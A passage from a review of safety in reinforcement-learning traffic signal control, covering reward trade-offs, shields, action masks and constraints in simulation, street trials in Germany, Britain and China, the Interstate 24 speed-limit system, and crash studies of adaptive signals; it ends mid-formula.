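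A collision counts as "serious" if a vehicle stays stopped for more than 30 seconds, regardless of the speed of the impact. A violent crash would count as minor if both cars moved clear within that time. The definition is therefore partly a measure of traffic flow, because it depends on how long a crash blocks the road.

After training, serious collisions fell by 75 per cent, from 424 to 106, and average distance travelled more than quadrupled, but stopped time rose by 110 per cent. Nuthakki explains that the simulator removes badly crashed cars, so a run with fewer crashes has more traffic left to queue. Cars that stay in the simulation can also travel further, which makes both the distance and stopped-time results harder to interpret. Nuthakki adds that the reward had to be adjusted extensively because improving safety often worsened congestion, and vice versa.

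Chan and colleagues instead make the trade-off between safety and throughput explicit by assigning each conflict a monetary cost. They trained their model on a simulated intersection in Melbourne, where a controller can choose among seven arrangements of permitted and protected turns. In their case study, longer protected turns appeared to reduce risk, but too much protection wasted green time and increased congestion. A city could dispute the price they put on a crash more easily than it could dispute a weight of 0.5.

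### Weights, danger measures and baselines

Li and colleagues varied the weights at the artificial intersection and found the best balance when safety and efficiency had similar weights. The effect of equal weights depends on the units in the reward. They make one collision as bad as one second of waiting if the reward counts waiting in seconds, but as bad as one hour of waiting if it counts in hours. A designer who copied the weights without the scaling could get a very different controller.

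Removing the flow term does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues trained a controller for the single Cologne intersection on collisions alone, average delay rose to 707 seconds, more than ten times the delay under fixed timing, and the controller served about half as many vehicles. It had 6.9 collisions, no better than CFLight-R's 5.3. Cars that can't move rarely collide, so training on collisions alone did little to teach the controller to let them go.

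Essa and Sayed also left delay out of their reward, yet their controller reduced it, probably because of how they measured danger. Their conflict models predict more conflicts when queues are long and when fewer cars arrive on green, so a controller that lowers the predicted number will tend to shorten queues and prevent stops. Rear-end conflicts and delay share a cause, so one policy can reduce both. Left-turn collisions are different, because a protected turn takes green time from other traffic.

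The baseline also affects whether safety and flow appear to improve together. Gong and colleagues, Essa and Sayed, and the researchers in Surrey compared their controllers with conventional signal timing, which leaves room to improve both safety and flow. Their results show that a safer controller can also reduce delay compared with existing signals, but not how much further a learned controller could have reduced it without the safety term.

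At the single Cologne intersection in the CFLight results, CFLight-R added about 15 seconds of delay per vehicle for some 2,000 vehicles and prevented about 35 collisions, compared with the learner without safety terms. That is about 14 minutes of waiting per collision prevented, which almost anybody would accept. If collisions were a thousand times rarer and the added delay stayed the same, preventing each one would take about 240 hours of waiting.

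## Simulation experiments that restrict the controller's actions

Designers can avoid choosing a reward penalty for collisions by blocking the controller's most dangerous actions. Researchers have tested this in simulation with overrides, action masks and constraints. Controllers with a hard restriction never broke the rule it enforced. But of these experiments, only *SafeLight* counted collisions, and a few still happened in situations its rules didn't cover. In several others, the "constraint" or "shield" limits something other than crash risk, such as skipped phases or long queues.

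### One set of left-turn rules, used in three ways

Du and colleagues turned the left-turn guidelines in FHWA's signal timing manual into an automatic check of whether the learner's chosen phase is unsafe in current traffic. For example, the check rejects a permitted left turn when oncoming vehicles are approaching fast. The learner's own reward covers only waiting time. Du and colleagues added the check to the learner in three ways.

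The override version is a shield. If a permitted left turn fails the check, the left-turn signal turns red and drivers wait for a protected turn. The learner's reward stays the same.

The reward version lets the learner's choice stand but penalises it. The size of the penalty depends on how strongly the learner prefers unsafe actions. If p(a) is the learner's preference for action a, and s(a) is the preference that the safety check recommends, the gap between them is

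D = Σ s(a) · log(s(a)/p(a))

Suppose the check assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a protected turn and 10 per cent to a permitted one. D is 0.37 for a learner that splits its probability evenly and 1.76 for one that puts 90 per cent on the permitted turn, so the second learner's penalty is nearly five times as large.

The loss version uses the same gap in the formula that updates the neural network:

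loss = λ₁ · (prediction error)² + λ₂ · D

Each update then pushes the network's preferences directly towards safe actions. A penalty in the reward works less directly, but it also lowers the estimated value of earlier actions that led to the unsafe choice.

To get enough collisions to compare, Du and colleagues raised the probability that SUMO's drivers ignore vehicles already in the intersection. They call this stress testing. The table gives averages over ten runs at an artificial four-way intersection where the learner could pick any phase.

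| Controller | Average delay (s) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learner rewarded for flow only | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Fixed timing | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| SafeLight, override | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| SafeLight, loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Weighted reward, no safety rules | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Separate Q-values (Gong and colleagues) | 25.47 | 7.3 |

All three SafeLight versions had less delay and fewer collisions than fixed timing. Compared with the flow-only learner, the override added about six seconds of delay per vehicle and removed 99 per cent of collisions. The loss version added only 2.4 seconds but left 3.8 collisions per run.

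The table does not show whether the override or the reward version is safer. The override version averaged 0.2 collisions per run, or two in ten runs, and the reward version had none. If the two were equally safe, there would still be a one in four chance that both collisions happened in the override version's runs.

The method of Gong and colleagues did no better than fixed timing here, although in the *CFLight* tests at a Cologne intersection it had well under half as many collisions as fixed timing. Du and colleagues argue that methods that weigh safety against flow are very sensitive to their settings. The table also lists a different learning algorithm for the flow-only learner than for the SafeLight versions. If this is correct, some of the difference in results may come from the algorithm.

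Fixed timing is also an easy baseline to beat. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that researchers often compare learned controllers with fixed timing, even though actuated control is the prevailing practice.

### Collisions that the override missed

Du and colleagues also tested the override with a second learning algorithm. The override removed 94 per cent of the flow-only learner's collisions at the artificial intersection and 86 per cent at a real one in Cologne. They had expected it to prevent every collision, so they replayed the remaining ones to see what had gone wrong.

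Du and colleagues found two kinds of conflict between vehicles, both involving a yellow light. In one, a left-turning car entered on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In the other, a car entered on yellow, was still in the intersection when its light turned red, and came into conflict with an opposing vehicle. Red clearance time is meant to prevent the second kind of collision, but SUMO adds none by default. The override enforced its left-turn rules correctly, but those rules don't cover how long the yellow and red last, which the researchers left for later work.

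The reward version avoided some collisions that the override missed. It may have learned to avoid permitted turns in general, which would also keep cars out of the situations where those collisions occur. A learner with an override has no incentive to do this, because the override corrects each unsafe choice as it comes up.

Taking delay and collisions together, the reward version did best at the artificial intersection when the order of phases was fixed, but the override did best in Cologne, both with a fixed order and with a free choice of phase. The override also kept collisions low throughout training, which matters for any controller that keeps learning on a real street.

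Du and colleagues also checked whether blocking a left turn could leave the controller with only unsafe choices later. They reasoned that either oncoming traffic clears and drivers can turn, or it keeps coming and drivers wait for the protected phase, and concluded that neither outcome is unsafe. This reasoning is an informal version of the look-ahead calculation that shield designers use.

Letting the learner pick any phase at any time generally led to more collisions than keeping the phases in a fixed order. A weighted reward that worked well with a fixed order failed to keep collisions down when the learner could choose freely. These results favour more limited designs such as Alsaqabi's, where the learner sets only the length of each green.

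### A map of legal phase changes

*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) compares an override with an action mask. The experiments used traffic measured during an afternoon rush hour in a SUMO model of an intersection in Lemgo, a German town where a street trial later took place.

The signal has eight phases, including one that is red for everybody. Müller and Sabatelli represented them as a graph, with a point for each phase and an arrow for each legal change. For example, the controller must go through the all-red phase, and stay there for several seconds, to switch from green for east–west traffic to green for north–south traffic. A phase that lets pedestrians cross must last at least ten seconds before their light turns red. Each phase also has an arrow to itself, which lets the controller stay in that phase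 until it reaches its maximum length.

A function f determines which arrows are open, given the past phases H and their durations D. The mask then allows phase i if at least one open arrow leads to it:

mᵢ = 1 if f((x, i), H, D) = 1 for some phase x, and 0 otherwise

The learner can choose only among phases with a mask value of 1. Traffic engineers calculate the times between conflicting greens beforehand, so the learner has no control over them.

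The safety mask still allowed some behaviour that would annoy drivers. In training, the controller sometimes ended the east–west green, held all traffic at red for more than six seconds, and then gave the green back to east–west traffic because more cars had arrived there. This sequence is legal and may even maximise the reward. Müller and Sabatelli wrote extra rules against such sequences and combined them with the mask, so that a phase had to satisfy both.

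Five controllers were trained with each of three methods. One method used a safety layer, a type of shield. If the learner chose an illegal action, the signal stayed in its current phase, or moved to the next one if that phase had reached its maximum length. The other two methods used the mask, one with the extra rules and one without. The figures below are averages for the best three controllers of each type, and the waits are the longest in each lane or at each crossing.

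| | Safety layer | Mask | Mask with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest vehicle wait | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Longest pedestrian wait | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Travel time | 53.1 s | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |
| Training runs that got stuck | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The safety layer and the mask enforce the same safety rules, so their results differ because of how well the learner trained. With the safety layer, two of the five training runs got stuck on a poor policy. The mask avoided this, and most of its runs reached a good score in a little over half as many steps. Müller and Sabatelli attribute this to the smaller number of actions the learner had to explore. However, performance with the mask dropped sharply early in training, and the drop is unexplained.

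Although every phase change was legal, pedestrians did worse under the mask because the reward gives the longest wait in each lane a weight of 0.8 and the longest wait at each crossing a weight of only 0.2. Cutting the wait in one lane by one second therefore offsets adding four seconds at one crossing. On average, the masked controllers cut the wait by about nine seconds per lane and added fewer than five per crossing.

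The five masked controllers also differed from one another. Under three of them, vehicles waited for up to 51 or 52 seconds and pedestrians for 19 to 22. Under the other two, vehicles waited for 57 to 59 seconds and pedestrians for about 15. The mask permits both kinds of policy, so the reward and chance determine which one a controller learns.

Adding the extra rules brought the pedestrian wait back down to 14.8 seconds. Forbidding the signal from returning to the street that has just had green probably helped pedestrians too, because everyone waiting on the other side would otherwise have to wait through another green. The experiment shows that a better learner can make some road users worse off if the reward gives them little weight, though a pedestrian wait of 18.7 seconds is short and nothing in the experiment suggests it was dangerous.

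Müller and Sabatelli did not count collisions. They assume the graph ensures safety, which is reasonable as long as the calculated times suit the drivers and pedestrians who use the intersection.

### A rule against two greens

Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024), in *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, enforced a much simpler rule, that only one of four groups of lanes can have a green light at a time. They used a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which tokens move between places and a step can happen only if the places leading into it hold enough tokens. The four groups share a single token marked "safe". Turning a group's light green takes the token, and no other group can get green until turning the light red puts it back. Engineers can check properties like this on the diagram, without analysing the neural network.

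Sachweh and colleagues used the net in two ways. A wrapper around the simulation blocked illegal actions and replaced them with doing nothing. A modified learner also used the net inside its update, so that it considered only legal next actions:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that the net allows in state s′. Without this restriction, the learner might value a state highly because of an action it can never take there.

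The modified learner never chose an illegal action. The average wait was 6.6 time steps with its best version and 7.2 with the best ordinary learner. After training, 35 and 39 per cent of the actions chosen by the two best ordinary learners were illegal, and the wrapper blocked all of them. Some were probably harmless, such as turning a light red when it was already red.

The ordinary learners had little reason to stop choosing illegal actions, because an illegal choice only meant that nothing changed for one step. Sachweh and colleagues had tried rewards that included a bonus for legal actions, but the two best learners came from runs without it. This illustrates why a shield has to stay on after training.

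The learned controllers also produced far shorter waits than two fixed sequences of greens. Those sequences did better than the variations that Sachweh and colleagues tried, but they were still weak baselines because they gave each group of lanes a green lasting only one or two time steps.

The Petri net has no yellow interval or red clearance interval, so a controller can turn one light red and give conflicting traffic green in the next step, when cars may still be inside the intersection. Conflict monitors on real streets already enforce the proven rule that only one light is green at a time. Sachweh and colleagues suggest extending the method to timed Petri nets, which could in principle represent the missing intervals.

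### American phase rules

American controllers combine movements in a pattern called the dual ring. Eight numbered movements form two rings of four, and one movement from each ring has green at any time. A barrier separates the main street's movements from the side street's, and both rings must cross it together, so the two streets never have green at the same time.

Researchers have been adding safety rules to learned controllers for several years. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning An Exploratory Investigation* (2019) describes a rule-checking module that limited the learner to valid signal combinations and enforced a ten-second minimum green. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an action mask for the full dual ring in a simulation of a real corridor. When the timing rules require the current movement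 to continue, the mask blocks every other option.

Many other controllers have been trained without such rules. To test how such controllers would perform once a real signal imposed the rules, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, trained controllers in one simulation and ran them in a second that stood in for the real street. At two American locations, Tempe and Bullhead City, only the second simulation enforced the dual-ring rules. Some versions of the rules prohibited about 43 per cent of the phase changes the controllers could make in training. The strictest version allowed only one phase to follow each phase. If a controller selected a prohibited change, the signal kept its current phase.

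The phase rules made travel times worse, but by less than most of the other differences that Al Rafi and colleagues tested. Travel times worsened most under delayed execution, where the requested phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late because the signal runs a countdown first. Some of the remedies for the phase rules used a mask at deployment, which replaced an illegal choice with the controller's highest-ranked legal one. Remedies recovered most of the loss from both the phase rules and the delay.

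The small loss weakens the argument that safety rules make learned controllers much less efficient. But the result comes from only two places, and the simulation leaves out pedestrians. Rules on pedestrian crossing times are among those that take the most green time from vehicles.

Al Rafi and colleagues also changed the goal between training and deployment. In one case, the new goal gave weight to near misses measured by time to collision, which the controller could not observe in training. The remedies were less reliable for these changes than for the phase rules, and some could make a controller perform worse than it would with no remedy. A designer can write a phase rule into a mask in advance, but a controller has to learn about a safety goal from results, which in this test were only a total score at the end of each run.

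Hard rules also have to use safe values. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), the simulator handles all timing and safety rules, and the learner can't change them. But yellow and red clearance together last two seconds, less than half of what the 80-foot intersection in the earlier example needs at 50 km/h.

### Limits that a controller can exceed

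Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, used a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier instead of a mask. They simulated networks of 12 to 48 intersections based on Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Their constraints set three limits:

| Limit | Violation |
|---|---|
| GreenTime | A light stays green for more than 40 time steps |
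| PhaseSkip | The signal skips a phase more than 16 times in a row |
| GreenSkip | The signal skips a light more than 4 times in a row |

These limits are meant to make the controller fairer and more realistic, but they are quite loose. The controllers act every ten seconds, so if a time step is one action, a green could last 400 seconds before it counted as too long. Satheesh and Powell list fewer collisions among the demands on real signals, but they did not measure collisions. Their simulator also has no yellow lights. Signals that are about to change show red for five seconds, so drivers never have to decide whether to stop for a yellow.

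The cost is the share of lights or phases that exceed a limit, averaged over all intersections. Satheesh and Powell set the allowed cost at zero. A separate neural network learns to predict the cost of each action, and the multiplier λ rises in proportion to the prediction. They chose this design because an existing method relies on estimates that can be unstable early in training.

Violations fell but didn't disappear, even with the limit at zero. The weight λ may have risen too slowly to stop them. It started at 0.01 and had a learning rate of 0.0001. If it was updated once per episode, as the published algorithm describes, and the predicted cost never exceeded 1, then λ could not have passed about 0.15 in the 1,400 episodes of training. Satheesh and Powell acknowledge that averaging over the whole network also makes it hard to correct one intersection that keeps breaking a limit.

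The experiments compared the proposed method with three others that subtract a fixed penalty of 0.2 times the cost. The proposed method had the fewest violations in almost every test. Its reward was 10 to 13 per cent higher on average, but it served only 4 per cent more vehicles than the strongest competitor, with only 3 per cent less delay. In Hangzhou, that competitor served more vehicles under all three limits. When all three limits applied at once, it also had slightly better traffic flow overall, but more violations.

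Limits on skipping could make traffic signals safer or more dangerous. Drivers and pedestrians whose turn comes regularly may have less reason to cross on red. But Satheesh and Powell suggest that these limits push the controller to change phases too often, and on a real street each extra change adds another yellow light. Their experiment doesn't include yellow lights or pedestrians or count collisions, so it can't show which effect is larger.

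### Safety defined as smooth traffic

Some researchers use the word "safety" for traffic flow itself. Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, report a safety rate of 95.2 per cent for their controller on a simulated grid of 16 intersections, compared with 69 per cent for a standard learner and 58 per cent for fixed timing. The rate is the share of simulation runs with no violation of their "traffic safety constraints", which are:

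- an average queue of no more than 50 vehicles per intersection
- an expected longest wait of no more than 120 seconds
- throughput of at least 80 per cent of a baseline

This definition could classify a run with many crashes as safe if traffic kept moving, and a traffic jam with no crashes as unsafe. Shortening the yellow light would tend to reduce queues and waits and raise throughput, so it would make a controller look safer on all three measures.

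Chandra and colleagues obtained these figures with a method that resembles a formal safety guarantee. It uses a Lyapunov function, a number that is low when the system is close to a desired state and rises as it moves away. The controller favours actions that it predicts will lower this number. If its predictions are accurate enough, a theorem limits how far the constraints can be exceeded on average in the long run. In the tests, the number fell as required 92.3 per cent of the time. Removing this requirement raised the reward slightly but reduced the safety rate to 71.4 per cent.

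The experiment is evidence that the method can keep a network of signals from becoming congested. The function's desired state is "the uncongested baseline state", so even a perfect guarantee would cover only congestion.

A shield can have the same limitation. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, built one that overrides a signal controller to balance queues. At a crossing with n, s, e and w cars waiting on the four approaches, the shield tries to keep this cost low:

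|max(n, s) − max(e, w)|

If the longest queue is two cars on the north–south road and nine on the east–west road, the penalty is 7. Each override also adds a fixed penalty, so the shield overrides the controller only when the expected improvement in balance outweighs it. The shield estimates how queues will change by counting what happened in similar situations, giving less weight to older observations. Every 500 seconds, it recalculates its policy from the updated estimates.

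The shielded controller gave each direction 20 seconds in turn. This worked until Pranger and colleagues changed the traffic so that 65 per cent of cars arrived from one direction. Waiting times then rose steeply without the shield but were orders of magnitude lower with it. A higher penalty for each override only delayed the improvement. The result was similar in a simulation of part of Helsinki, where a blocked highway sent traffic through side streets and shields controlled six intersections.

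In a third test, the shield balanced bus waiting times instead of car queues. Buses waited less and other traffic waited more, as intended. The three tests included no rules against dangerous actions and no crash counts. Pranger and colleagues left tests with learned controllers for future work.

A designer could add a safety penalty to the same kind of shield, for instance for ending a green light while a car is too close to stop comfortably. But a long enough queue on the other road could outweigh this penalty, as it could any other.

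## Street trials and city deployments of learned signal control

Learned controllers have run traffic signals on real streets since 2020, and their developers mostly report shorter travel times. The results described here do not include crash data, except for one poorly documented figure from Chengdu, China. Better crash evidence comes from older signals that adapt to traffic without reinforcement learning. A learned speed-limit system on an American highway shows how often safety rules have to correct a policy in real traffic.

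### One intersection in Lemgo

The KI4LSA trial in Lemgo, Germany, ended in August 2022 after 30 months and about €1.2 million in federal funding. The research institute that led it had planned to control ten signals along one street. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's closing press release, *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), equipping the intersections took so much work that the team had to settle for one.

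Müller (2024) describes the system in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*. Cameras and radar measured the traffic, and a roadside computer ran the learned policy. A safety layer between the policy and the lamps enforced the rules for safe signal changes. It could use the override, the action mask, or both, which Müller and Sabatelli had compared in simulation. The signal's ordinary control device then carried out the choice.

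The reward contained only travel time:

r = −(α₁ × vehicle travel time + α₂ × pedestrian travel time)

The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between drivers and pedestrians. Nothing in the reward discouraged crashes, so only the safety layer and the control device protected against them.

The team trained the image-recognition software on about 6,400 daytime pictures. It recognised cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers, but not pedestrians. One of the two wireless links between the sensors and the cabinet had outages, while the other was more stable.

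To measure the effect on the street, the team compared the learned controller with the conventional one nine times. Each comparison covered one to several hours of medium or heavy traffic, and the team chose periods with very similar volumes. On average, travel time was about 10 per cent shorter with the learned controller.

A controller could have appeared to save time by pushing the queue back beyond the cameras' view. Müller therefore checked Google data on travel times for 300 metres in each direction, and these also fell. The institute's figures of 15 to 20 per cent less noise and pollution, however, come from simulation.

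Neither publication reports crashes, conflicts or pedestrians' travel times on the street. The comparisons were too short for crash counts to be useful. If all nine added up to 50 hours under the learned controller, an intersection with five crashes a year would average 0.03 crashes in that time. Near misses are more frequent, and the team could in principle have looked for them in the camera and radar data.

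A successor project, KISLEK, ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and returned to simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's page *Project KISLEK* describes a plan to coordinate several signals on a busy street in Bremerhaven, with a safety controller to guarantee compliance with all safety requirements. The page gives no results.

Another German project was still in simulation in November 2025. In *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung*, Eckel (2025) presented a system for Ingolstadt that adjusts signal timings within fixed, safe phase sequences. Eckel considered a street test realistic in the near future.

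### Greater Manchester and Cambridge

The British company VivaCity seems to have used reinforcement learning at a real traffic signal before the Lemgo project, which Fraunhofer IOSB-INA calls the world's first such use. Traffic Technology Today (2020) reports that VivaCity's system went live early that year and controlled three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September. The Lemgo project began around March 2020. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity describes its method as reinforcement learning, trained in simulation and then run on live sensor data.

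VivaCity later controlled five junctions with a single learned policy. At another stage, it ran the system at one Manchester junction from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring, with automatic alerts for faults and poor performance.

At one junction, VivaCity reports an average of 43 seconds over 57,660 journeys with its system and 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys with the existing one, an improvement it gives as 23 per cent. This sample is far larger than a few hours of traffic would provide.

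The learned system showed no such gain in Cambridge, where it faced a stronger competitor and produced journey times similar to those of a recently recalibrated MOVA system. MOVA is a British method that adjusts the signals at a junction to the traffic it detects. Connecting Cambridgeshire still counts the pilot as a success because the sensors detected pedestrians and cyclists better than traditional equipment, which could allow the signals to give them priority. That might also improve safety, but these accounts contain no crash or conflict figures.

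### Beijing's 2026 deployments

Deployments in Chinese cities are much larger. In June, Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reported that an AI system was running signals at 19 intersections in the Haidian district. The system can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and it lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds when an intersection is congested. In August, Beijing Daily's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) described a different system at 62 intersections in the Chaoyang district.

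| District | Intersections | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian | 19 | At 13 of them, speeds up about 21% and a congestion index down about 19% |
| Chaoyang | 62 | Average delay down at least 15% at the main intersections, by up to 30% at the best; stops on main roads down 25.2% |

A round trip through 58 signals on Chaoyang Road outside rush hour used to involve 18 or 19 stops and now involves seven or eight. Neither article describes comparison streets or says how long the measurements lasted. Beijing Daily contrasts the Haidian system with fixed timing, a weak baseline that also exaggerates the gains from learned controllers in simulation. It contrasts the Chaoyang system with police officers who watched congested spots at rush hour and adjusted signals by hand when necessary.

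It is unclear whether either system uses reinforcement learning. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, names the firm ZKBRAIN in connection with the Haidian system but mentions only "proprietary algorithms". A program could choose among 200 plans using a learned policy, a traffic model or a fixed formula. The Chaoyang system has five software agents, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. It completes a round of inspection every 15 to 20 minutes, which sounds more like regular retiming than a policy that picks a phase every few seconds.

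Longer greens could help or harm safety. Suppose four phases share a 90-second cycle and each gets the full 15 extra seconds. The cycle grows to 150 seconds, so each approach has 24 yellows an hour instead of 40, and fewer drivers have to decide suddenly whether to stop. But a pedestrian who just misses the walk signal waits up to a minute longer and may be more tempted to cross on red.

The two Beijing Daily articles make no claim about crashes. The Haidian system tracks vehicles and pedestrians and alerts the authorities when cyclists and other non-motorised traffic run red lights. If the city kept this data, it could compare violations and near misses under the old and new timing.

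Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) describe a third system, in Beijing's Tongzhou district, in *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case study for a United Nations initiative. They report that average speed rose by 15.6 per cent and travel time on main roads fell by 32.5 per cent. On the same roads, a 15.6 per cent rise in speed would shorten journeys by only 13.5 per cent, so the two figures presumably cover different roads or periods. The method is again described only as "AI", and the study includes no crash data.

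### Other Chinese cities and the need for a fallback

Shanghai's police use an AI model at 360 intersections, where average speeds rose by 12.9 per cent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Traffic-R1 is a clearer case of reinforcement learning, as it is a language model trained by that method to control signals. Zou, Yang and colleagues report in *Traffic-R1* (2025) that it manages signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day and has cut average queues by more than 5 per cent.

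The only crash figure comes from Chengdu. OECD's *AI-Powered Traffic Lights Slash Congestion and Accidents in Chengdu* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that accident rates fell by 33.8 per cent on a 3.1 km road after traffic police installed AI signals. The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, gives no number of crashes, period or comparison road. Even with perfect records and no regression to the mean, the road would have needed about 58 crashes beforehand for that fall to be two standard errors from no change. On this evidence, the figure is worth investigating but can't support an estimate of how learned signals affect crashes.

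*AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a Beijing News comment on the Chaoyang system, calls for a proper plan for people to take over if equipment fails, the weather is extreme or the network goes down. The signals should then return quickly to conventional control, to avoid widespread traffic chaos. Lemgo's wireless outages suggest this is a practical concern. The handover must also be safe. If the policy fails in the middle of a phase change, the roadside controller still has to complete the yellow and red clearance times, which is easiest when it times them itself.

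### How often rules corrected a policy on Interstate 24

The Lemgo publications don't report how often the safety layer overruled the policy. Comparable figures exist for Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where a learned system sets variable speed limits to slow drivers before they reach congestion. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's launch on a 17-mile stretch on 8 March 2024. Every 30 seconds, the policy chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each of 67 overhead gantries.

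The first rule forbids the speed limit from dropping by more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next when traffic is slowing. The team had tried to teach this through the reward, but *MARVEL* (2023), their earlier simulation study, explains that even a large penalty could not guarantee compliance. They therefore added an action mask. If the next gantry down the road shows 40 mph, the mask removes every limit above 50 mph from the available choices.

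Three further rules, which the team calls safety guards, can change the policy's choice after the mask:

- Speed matching keeps the posted limit close to the speed of traffic. If cars are doing 43 mph and the policy chooses 30, the guard raises the limit to 50, or to 10 mph above the next gantry's limit if that is lower.
- The maximum-limit rule prevents a gantry from showing more than the legal limit for its stretch of road.
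- The debounce rule removes a single high limit between two lower ones, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

The traffic centre's own software then checks the limits again before posting them. Before the launch, the team also ran the policy on live sensor data without letting it control the signs.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table gives the share of these decisions that a safety guard changed, first for all gantries and then excluding those with a lower maximum limit.

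| Direction and time | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 21.6% | 7.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 12.6% | 2.4% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 15.6% | 13.5% |

The paper's headline claim that the policy operates up to 98 per cent of the time corresponds to the lowest number in the table. Most corrections across all gantries have a harmless cause. The policy learned as if every gantry could show 70 mph, so the maximum-limit rule corrects it whenever traffic flows freely on a stretch with a lower limit. The peak-hour figures are more informative. During those hours, when congestion makes warnings most useful, the guards changed more than one in eight decisions on the eastbound 70 mph gantries, mainly to match the speed of traffic.

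These figures also omit the mask's effect. When the mask removes a forbidden limit and the policy selects another, Zhang and colleagues count the result as the policy's own decision. The rules therefore influenced more decisions than the table shows, but how many more is unknown.

The learned policy gave better warnings than the rule-based system it replaced. When traffic ahead was moving at less than 30 mph, the policy showed the minimum limit in advance 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for the old rules, with about the same rate of false warnings. These figures are based on data from a dense network of cameras. The policy's success rate appeared to be 98.0 per cent when measured with the coarser radar data it also used as input, so evaluating a system with its own sensors can overstate its performance.

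### Crashes on Interstate 24

Zhang and colleagues report a 26 per cent lower crash rate, but the underlying figures are much less favourable. They compared the year before variable speed limits began in June 2023 with the year after, and separated crashes by whether the system was showing a reduced limit at the time. For the earlier year, they worked out when the system would have shown one.

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
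|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Crashes fell by 14 per cent under reduced limits and rose by 12 per cent at other times. The headline figure seems to be the sum of these two percentages. The total barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 per cent. With roughly 500 crashes in each year, that fall is less than one standard error.

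Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Earlier warnings plausibly could, but there was no comparison road. The analysis also can't isolate the effect of learning, because the older rule-based system set the limits for most of the second year and the learned policy was in control for only about the last 15 weeks. Zhang and colleagues call the crash results preliminary.

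### The crash record of older adaptive signals

Adaptive signals change their timing in response to measured traffic, and agencies have used them long enough to build up crash records. In *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System*, Ma, Fontaine and colleagues (2015) studied 47 intersections in Virginia, with 235 intersection-years of data from before adaptive control was installed and 66 from after. Using the empirical Bayes method to correct for regression to the mean, they estimated that crashes fell by 17 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 7 to 27 per cent).

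Fewer stops on the main road could explain this, since each stop risks a rear-end crash. But the 8 per cent fall in fatal and injury crashes was not statistically significant, and the benefit varied between corridors.

A later federal study, *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), found no evidence of a change in safety in Florida and Texas, except for a 44 per cent fall in rear-end crashes. In Virginia, total crashes fell by 13.3 per cent, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Fatal and severe crashes there fell by 36 per cent and angle crashes by 40 per cent, both significant at the 5 per cent level. Tang (2020), in *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describes earlier findings as mixed and criticises many of the studies for small samples or weak designs.

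Adapting to traffic doesn't seem to make signals more dangerous in general, and it may make them safer. This applies more to learned controllers that only adjust green times within a fixed sequence, because they resemble these older adaptive systems. A controller that can pick any phase at any time could show drivers sequences that no adaptive signal in these studies produced.

Avelar and colleagues also compared the benefits of adaptive signals with their cost. With a 13.3 per cent fall in crashes, the benefits were 65.56 times the cost. With no effect on crashes, they were still 25.46 times the cost, so an agency can justify the signals without any safety benefit. But the difference between the two ratios means the crash reduction was worth about 1.6 times as much as the operational benefits, such as shorter delays. If a rise in crashes costs as much as an equal fall saves, an increase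 of a little over 8 per cent would cancel the operational benefits.

### How much data a crash study needs

An increase of 8 per cent is hard to detect. Suppose researchers compare crashes at the same intersections over equal periods before and after a change. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of a fraction δ, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. If crashes vary only by chance, the number they need in the first period is

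N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − δ)/δ²

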